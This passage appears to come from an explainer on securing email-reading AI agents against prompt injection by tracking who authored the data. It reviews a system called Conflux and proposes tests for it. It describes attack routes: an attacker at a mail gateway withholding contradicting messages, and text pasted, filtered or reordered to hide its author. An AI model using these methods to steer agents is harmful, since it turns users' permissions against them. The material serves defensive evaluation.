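The assumption about accurate records is the hardest to meet. If Ana pasted a paragraph from Ben's email into her notes and the system recorded her as the only author, Ben would disappear from the decision context. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a less obvious failure, in which an attacker who controls a mail gateway delivers one trusted person's message but holds back another that contradicts it. The attacker changes what the model does without writing any of the text that reaches it. A spam filter or search tool could have the same effect on Ana's agent.

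Keeping a longer list of possible authors is safer, but it blocks more useful work. The researchers measured this in 351 artificial cases, without using a language model. The agent could do the task safely in 208 of them and was open to attack in 48.

| Who the system recorded | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Vulnerable cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
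| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| The people who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The last row is probably too optimistic for an agent, because a system can verify who wrote each email but not which emails influenced the model.

*Conflux* also reports AgentDojo runs with small models, but those runs only read data. The agents never sent, paid or changed anything, so the authorization rule had nothing to block, and the runs don't show how well it stops attacks or how much useful work it prevents. The other results come from small formal models, including one with a single principal and a single permission. Delegation is specified but not enabled in the running system, so Ana couldn't yet grant Ben permission for one particular action.

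### Evidence a deployed system would need

Before Ben or Chen relies on such a system, they should see tests in which agents can send messages and change files in a test company. Each task should have a harmless version and a manipulated one, and the results should include both successful attacks and legitimate work that the checks blocked. Some of the manipulated emails should name a third person as the recipient, to test the gap in robust declassification. The tests should use the company's actual permissions, because invented ones could make the authorization rule look more or less practical than it is.

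A separate test should cover the records. Testers could paste one person's text into another's file, hide a message with a filter, or change the order of search results, then count how often the system fails to record the person responsible. They should also withdraw a permission just before the agent acts, to check that the system detects the withdrawal in time.

These tests should include a simulated model that always follows injected instructions, as Zhou and colleagues did when they tested ELBA. Otherwise a good score might only mean that the current model ignored the attacks. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a small failure rate, and an attacker who knew the rules might find an attack the tests didn't cover.

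The company should also log every endorsement and have someone other than the agent's user review a sample. If employees routinely endorse whole emails to get their work done, good results from a laboratory test with narrow endorsements will be weak evidence that Ana is protected in practice.
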